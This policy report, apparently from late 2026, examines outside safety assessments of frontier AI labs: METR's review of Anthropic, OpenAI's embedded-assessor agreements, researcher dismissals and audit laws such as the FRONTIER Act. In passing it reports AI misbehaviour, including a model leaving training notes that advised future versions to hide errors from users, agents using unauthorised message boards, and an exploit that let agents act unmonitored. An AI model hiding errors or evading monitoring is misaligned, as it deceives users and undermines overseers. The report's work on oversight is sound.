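On 5 November, METR also published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

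This comes closer to an audit than most outside work on frontier AI, because METR checked a company's published claim against its internal records and said the claim fell short. Readers still can't tell by how much, because the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speedup. The October estimate also doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August to say AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work, because the two statements cover different dates and METR's figure for the overall pace includes causes other than AI.

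This finding was probably more uncomfortable for Anthropic than the doubling. The company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may well like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast. The main assessment is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic would let METR publish something commercially damaging.

The result could still have consequences under Anthropic's own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy in the coming weeks. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did in its decision on GPT-6 Astra. Plausible values range from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so two competent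 assessors could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR wrote that Anthropic then "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and news outlets reported the same. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR published a summary of it.

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that METR's findings depended on the missing information. The redaction statement, available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, refers readers to a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says this table or the surrounding text covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though it could not describe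 some of them clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

METR said the report fails to make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal given the stakes. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report* from earlier in the year, METR could say that the participating companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

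McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

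The second reason deserves some weight. If a particular training method doubled the pace of progress, describing it in a safety report could teach it to others. But the same argument could justify removing almost any evidence about the speed of research, and a company could use it to hide something embarrassing. Readers of the public version can't tell whether a removal was justified, so they have to trust METR to object if Anthropic goes too far.

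### Publishing a conclusion and letting readers check it

Anthropic let METR say that progress had roughly doubled and did not stop it from criticising the August risk report. This freedom is very valuable because a company that controlled METR's conclusions could have kept them from the public. But to judge whether METR is right, readers also need enough evidence to reproduce its conclusion or see where it went wrong.

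METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. So even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty can't be confident that another careful team would reach the same conclusions. McCandlish's agreement with many of the conclusions helps a little, since he has seen the evidence, but he speaks for the company under review.

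Public data can't replace the scores of unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its pace didn't lastingly change. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. METR could publish an overall trend that included those scores, but outsiders couldn't check them because they can't run the models.

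Disclosure is therefore "partly met" for the November assessment, even though METR was unusually open about what was missing. A second team with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish only whether it agreed. That would serve the same purpose as a back-check in Gujarat without revealing Anthropic's methods.

The October terms may produce more informative reports, since they limit Anthropic to narrowly defined redactions and let METR contest them. But METR would struggle to win a public dispute over a redaction because it couldn't describe the evidence. The terms that Reuters describes include no outside referee, so nobody outside the two organisations could settle whether a cut went too far or protected a trade secret.

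### How bank examiners differ

Large American banks have long had resident examiners, government supervisors who follow a single bank continuously, often from an office on its premises. Their daily work looks something like METR's at Anthropic, but the law gives the examiners much more power.

METR has none of the powers of a federal bank examiner. Anthropic invited it in, can refuse it information, and has no legal duty to act on what it finds. Federal examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and can question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners, keep them away from an awkward subject or end the examination. If the examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

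Bank examiners can also see many of the kinds of information that Anthropic withholds from METR. They routinely read customer files, and American law lets a bank show its regulator privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. A company that showed such documents to a private nonprofit would probably lose that protection, which makes it easier to understand why Anthropic excludes them.

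Unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it concluded. Examiners' reports are confidential, and a bank may not publish the report on itself. As with the private audit reports in Gujarat, this secrecy does less harm than Anthropic's redactions because the agency that receives the full report can punish the bank. Legal powers do not guarantee that problems get fixed, however. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but did not make it fix them before it collapsed in March 2023.

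No rule entitles a regulator to a copy of METR's full report on Anthropic. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the company for it.

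## OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that had signed agreements: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a research lab that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

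OpenAI wrote that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord that it and five other companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Four sets of terms

The terms below come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's descriptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash means that neither NPR nor Mother Jones reported a specific term on that point.

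Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Reward hacking is when the model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers want.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question examined | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How do models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's internals reveal during training? |
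| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
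| Contact with employees | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | — | The terms list no interviews | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Pay | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Approval of assessor's staff | — | — | OpenAI must approve each person | — |
| Publication and redaction | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report, on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Findings as the work progresses |

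None of the four seems to have published any results by early December 2026, so for now there are only terms to judge.

Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but six of its staff will now work inside OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had proposed almost the same four claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which argues that a developer must be able to make all of them with confidence to continue safely.

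Checking stated claims is closer to an audit than most tests are, but some of these claims are easier to check than others. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the third, while two competent testers could disagree about whether a test was "strong" enough to support the second. The choice of model also matters, because OpenAI limited Apollo's access to particular models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from the user. An assessment that included Sol might start with evidence against at least one of the claims.

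METR will be able to set its own priorities, but only within one training run. A training run is a sensible place to look, because agents were already using unauthorised message boards in training before the Hugging Face break-in. However, the scope excludes smaller runs and experiments. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

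OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. The summer review found an exploit that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A second test could show whether OpenAI's fixes work.

Goodfire's agreement looks more like consulting. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to evaluate a possible buyer. The work may well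 make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to count as an outside check.

### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce published the fullest account of its terms. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and assess how well the company's own alignment tests detect bad behaviour. The work will last six weeks from early December, which is about 28 working days excluding Christmas Day and New Year's Day. AEF-1's usual minimum is 20.

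Transluce can review OpenAI's tests and run some of its own on the models. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, Transluce's own tests could reveal what the first measurement missed. But OpenAI will open only some of its tests to review. If these happened to be its best ones, Transluce could form too favourable a view of the whole set. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem with their first transcripts.

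The people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are normal concerns for a company letting outsiders see unreleased models. It would be more worrying if OpenAI used these grounds to reject someone who had criticised the company.

During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse, but publication makes a refusal more embarrassing and lets readers see gaps they couldn't otherwise notice.

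The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal-only, and if Transluce found that a similar model had learned to deceive OpenAI's tests, it couldn't publish that.

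Redactions are a smaller problem. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, and it can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer review, which did not let METR and Redwood disclose redactions. Publication may also be delayed, because the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix findings before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but less so for a finding that OpenAI's tests are poor, especially if the company is about to rely on those tests to release a model.

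The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, so a bad finding will at least reach people who can act on it. But unlike Gujarat's regulator, the committee is not an outsider, and Transluce's terms don't require it to respond or to tell the public what it decided.

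On these terms, Transluce's pilot rates "partly met" on independence, disclosure and sanctions. Transluce controls its conclusions but not its access or its choice of staff. It can publish its methods and many of its results, but not results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Any penalty for OpenAI depends on a committee of OpenAI's foundation.

### When an employee tells an assessor something

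Records show what a model did, but employees often know why the company reacted as it did or which problems were left out of reports. Apollo can talk to some of them, but it can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring tool had been switched off for a week. If Apollo found the gap in the tool's records, it could publish the finding without OpenAI's help. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said. It is unclear how much detail Apollo could give about what OpenAI had refused to attest.

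There is a reasonable case for the rule. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement puts the company on record. If OpenAI falsely attested that the tool had run all week, it could hardly blame a misunderstanding in casual conversation. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important facts in writing, and normally can't give the accounts a clean opinion if the managers refuse.

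Apollo also has less leverage than a financial auditor. An auditor's refusal to give a clean opinion can cause a company trouble with its lenders and investors, whereas Apollo's note would at most embarrass OpenAI.

The rule may also expose the employee. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only five people knew about the monitoring gap, their managers could probably guess who had mentioned it. Employees outside the approved group have even less privacy. If one of them approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's report, which Boise State Public Radio published as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. In the terms it proposed in October, METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff.

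### The promise of employee-like access

Critics say the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx found it hard to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

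Some of the strongest evidence for this criticism comes from the assessors. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Apollo then accepted less access than that, though it describes the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

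Mother Jones objects more broadly that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.) The objection to OpenAI having the final say is persuasive. Different terms are not necessarily a problem, because a study of one training run needs different records from a study of alignment tests, but they make it easier for OpenAI to favour an undemanding assessor next time.

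OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and help establish best practices. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

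OpenAI had advice to draw on, although there was no agreed industry standard. On 21 September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disputes. On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or their findings had little influence on decisions. Transluce's agreement includes a way to escalate disputes, but at six weeks it falls short of the continuous assessment GovAI recommended. A month before OpenAI's agreements, Anthropic had announced closer to employee-level access for METR, so a rival evidently thought such access was workable.

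More importantly, the agreements can be judged against Altman's own promise. People can argue about what "employee-like" means, since ordinary employees can't see everything either, but the phrase is hard to apply to a pilot whose own participants say it doesn't fit. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as credible work that nobody forced OpenAI to arrange, but concludes that they do not meet the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI cited the White House accord without mentioning what Altman had said in September. The accord's commitment to independent assessment is looser and therefore easier to meet.

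OpenAI's claim that access will deepen is harder to judge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using "broader and deeper embedded access", but they have not settled the details. If that assessment publicly covers internal-only models, OpenAI will have kept much of its promise. Starting with a short pilot is sensible when the company doesn't yet know the assessors, but there is less reason to do so with METR and Apollo, which have worked with OpenAI for years.

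### The dismissals in October

OpenAI was still finalizing the agreements when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in.

The three researchers went public with the dispute on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of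 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang did not describe a similar explanation for her dismissal, but she said the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI rejected this account in a statement on 9 October, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. It said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal's sources had said the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI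 said the misconduct went further.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or with whom. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of the company because of its record in earlier disputes with staff, but accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details private. An employee who gave METR secrets that OpenAI had not agreed to share would have broken a rule that any company could reasonably enforce, but one who only answered METR's questions too frankly would not deserve to be fired.

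Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back entirely. It named METR as one of the four organisations in November, but METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed. Korbak concluded from the November agreements that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise.

Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons, its staff have seen the main contact for outside investigators lose his job and say that the company blamed his conversations with those investigators. A cautious employee might now be less candid and answer only the exact question an assessor asks. Assessors can list the documents a company refused to supply, but they would find it very hard to detect a warning that nobody gave them.

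In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The approved list for Apollo's pilot is a partial answer, because employees on it know that the company permits them to talk to Apollo. An employee who isn't on the list is probably safer going to the government. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns under its policy, which also recognises their right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. That right doesn't cover talking to METR or Apollo, which are private organisations.

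## Laws that require outside audits

METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators now work with Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A law could give outsiders a right of access and impose penalties based on what they find. Illinois passed the first American law of this kind in July 2026, but its audits don't start until 2028. The European Union can already inspect models and fine their developers, though it does not require a regular outside audit.

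A law can require developers to undergo an audit, require them only to publish safety documents, or create a register of qualified auditors that developers are free to ignore.

| Text | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lets the European Commission inspect models, restrict them and fine developers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Commits signatories to outside evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary |
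| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly outside audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Requires developers to publish safety documents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires developers to publish safety documents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate qualified auditors | Signed; procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
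| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act | Would require yearly audits and, for the largest developers, continuous assessment | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| White House Accord | Records a pledge by six companies | Voluntary |

### The European Union's power to inspect

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they can do all of this themselves.

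The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can then check on them. Four articles of the Act matter most here:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
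- Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access, whether on purpose or through negligence.

On paper, this satisfies the independence condition better than any of the voluntary arrangements, because the Commission chooses the experts and decides what they examine. Unannounced access is only "partly met". The Commission chooses when to request access, but its request must include reasons and a period for the developer to provide it, so the developer has advance warning.

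The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

A developer would also consider how likely the fine is. If it saw a 5% chance of paying the full €600 million, its expected penalty would be €30 million, or about half a day's turnover. It would probably fear having its model taken off the European market more than the fine.

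The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter comes closer to requiring outside tests. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also skip the test if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one.

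The first exception makes sense for minor updates, but the developer itself makes the comparison. The second could apply often, because there are only a few dozen external evaluators in the world. A developer that uses either exception has to justify it in a report to the AI Office. If outsiders tested the model, their available reports also go to the AI Office. The public is entitled to much less, since signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

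Signatories also decide for themselves which levels of risk are acceptable, though the Code calls for them to define those levels in measurable terms where possible. Meta refused to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

The Commission does not seem to have publicly fined a developer or restricted a general-purpose model under these articles in the four months since it gained the power to do so. That is a short time for a case of this kind, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The EU meets the sanctions condition in law, but developers do not yet know how willing the Commission is to use its powers.

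### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the act resembles laws in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that the three states now share, to which Illinois added an audit requirement and stronger rules for internal whistleblowing.

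Under the audit requirement, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The law has the developer "retain" the auditor, so the developer hires its own auditor, as the textile plants in Gujarat did before the reform. A rule on independence can exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is much harder to exclude one that wants its contract renewed. Independence is therefore "partly met", even though the law makes the audit compulsory.

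A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it was required to do, including what it promised in its own framework, but not whether those promises were good enough. The prospect of an audit also gives developers a reason to write vaguer promises, which are easier to keep.

The Act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The framework must address risks from internal use of models as well as from public releases. An auditor could therefore examine systems never meant for sale, such as the OpenAI system behind the Hugging Face break-in.

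Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one, so that they can fix any problems early. This is good advice and may well make the companies safer, but companies that follow it will have practiced before the official auditor examines them.

The whistleblower rules may help the auditor more. According to Skadden, developers can't use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from disclosing violations of the Act, and they can't retaliate against employees who do. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff have reason to want this protection. But it seems to cover only violations of the Act, so it may do little for an employee who thinks a lawful monitoring system is useless.

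The consequences of a bad audit for the developer are less clear. Illinois does not appear to require a clean report before a developer can release a model. Customers and officials could react to the published findings, and a developer that broke the Act could face enforcement. But a developer that fully followed a weak framework would pass the audit.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires an independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

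SB 53 does require a developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing its model's catastrophic risks. As with the Seoul commitments, a developer can comply by disclosing that nobody did. But SB 53, unlike those commitments, lets California seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer publishes nothing or breaks its own framework. An outside auditor would make it much easier for the state to find out that a developer had broken its framework.

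Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, explicitly does not require any developer to hire an auditor or undergo an audit, and the state will not assess any model under it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, nonetheless presents the bill as a "clear message that California is taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks".

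Instead, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which tells the agency what to consider:

- The auditor should have enough technical expertise and a method for assessing risks.
- It may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but the amount can't depend on the results.
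- It should not depend on that company for its operations or management, and should be free of the company's control when it reaches its conclusions.
- The agency needs a procedure for suspending or removing auditors, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's law would have created a commission on AI standards and safety, and its definition of an audit included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law omits the part that might have produced a measurable target and defines an audit only as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

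There is one reason for a developer to hire an auditor anyway. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer with a good audit could show it to the jury. (A bad one would presumably be just as relevant, so lawyers may advise some clients not to ask.)

AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The register could make it harder for developers to hire an obviously unqualified auditor, though it can't force them to give auditors access. The timing is convenient because California's procedures are due at the start of 2028, the year developers will need auditors to comply with Illinois law.

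### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. A "large" developer would need a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. A "very large" developer would also need continuous assessment by a federally licensed independent verification organization.

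| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who does it | A competent third party that the developer hires | A licensed organisation that the developer hires |
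| What it asks | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices adequate? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

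In both cases the outsiders would have a legal right of access to records, staff and systems, so they would not have to negotiate for it as Apollo and Transluce did. The developer could impose security rules, including requiring them to work on its premises and, for the compliance audit, limiting the notes they take. Verifiers would have to describe any material limits on their access in their reports.

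The bill bars the compliance auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. As in Illinois, the auditor would still have a reason to please a developer that might hire it again.

Verifiers would face stricter rules. To get a licence, an organisation would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and the department would have 180 days after enactment to define independence. It isn't obvious who would qualify. METR takes no payment from developers but uses a lot of their computing for free. Goodfire's research for OpenAI looks even harder to reconcile with an independence requirement.

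The bill's supporters emphasise competition between verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit Andrew Freedman runs, praises the bill for licensing several organisations, letting them improve their methods, and allowing the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill doesn't write technical standards into law, since they would soon be out of date.

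Both are right that Congress would be bad at writing test procedures. But if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers will compete partly by pleasing their clients, as Gujarat's auditors did.

Two rules in the bill, however, would discourage lenient verification. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore be less likely to lose its licence than a lenient one. The department could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident, or at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Assessments that recheck findings are the closest thing in any of these texts to Gujarat's back-checks, but Gujarat's were random and routine, while these would happen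 only if an official asked for them.

Verifiers would also get broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit could hardly take the job, because no insurer would cover it for a disaster costing billions. But this immunity would leave the threat of losing the licence as almost the only incentive for verifiers to be careful.

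### The bill's standard and penalties

Licensed verifiers would have to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

In an invented example, two verifiers agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and the model passes. The other puts it at 6%, for an expected loss of $60 billion, and the model fails. Nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to show that either verifier is wrong.

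It is also odd to let a large enough benefit excuse almost any risk. The people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk, and a developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could argue for a very dangerous release.

The target is therefore "partly met" at best. The bill as introduced leaves the hardest question, what standard to assess against, to later rules. Those rules could make the standard firmer, since verifiers would have to propose benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence, and the department would set minimum requirements for assessments.

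A large developer must comply with its own published framework, so any breach found in a compliance audit is a violation of the law. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, or up to $365 million for one violation that lasted a year. That is about 22% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large, but less than 2% for one with annual revenue of $20 billion.

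A bad report from a licensed verifier has weaker consequences, even though it deals with the more important question. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The verifier reports a weakness and recommends a fix.
2. Within 14 days the developer describes what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a summary, including that opinion.

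A developer that refused access or missed a deadline could pay a penalty, but this procedure doesn't require it to make the recommended fix. It could receive an opinion that its safeguards are inadequate, file the paperwork on time, and carry on without changing them. The department's licensing rules would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create such a requirement, but Congress would do better to put it in the bill.

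A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the suspension of a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison.

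These are by far the strongest sanctions in any of the American texts, but they apply only if a politically appointed Secretary chooses to act. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might have prevented something like the sudden ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models in June, or at least forced the department to give written reasons.

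The bill improves on METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which has no outside reviewer for disputed redactions. If the Attorney General or a participating state thinks a redaction in a verifier's report is too broad, the department must review it within 30 days and can read the full text. The rules for compliance audits are less clear. One clause entitles officials only to a redacted report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the department an unredacted copy.

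The bill's requirements would take effect slowly. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the first compliance audits would be due by July 2028. The licensing rules would be due in late December 2027, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the department granted that licence three months after issuing the rules, their deadline would fall in March 2029, when frontier models will probably be very different.

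### Whether federal law should override the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state laws by stopping states from adopting or enforcing any that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

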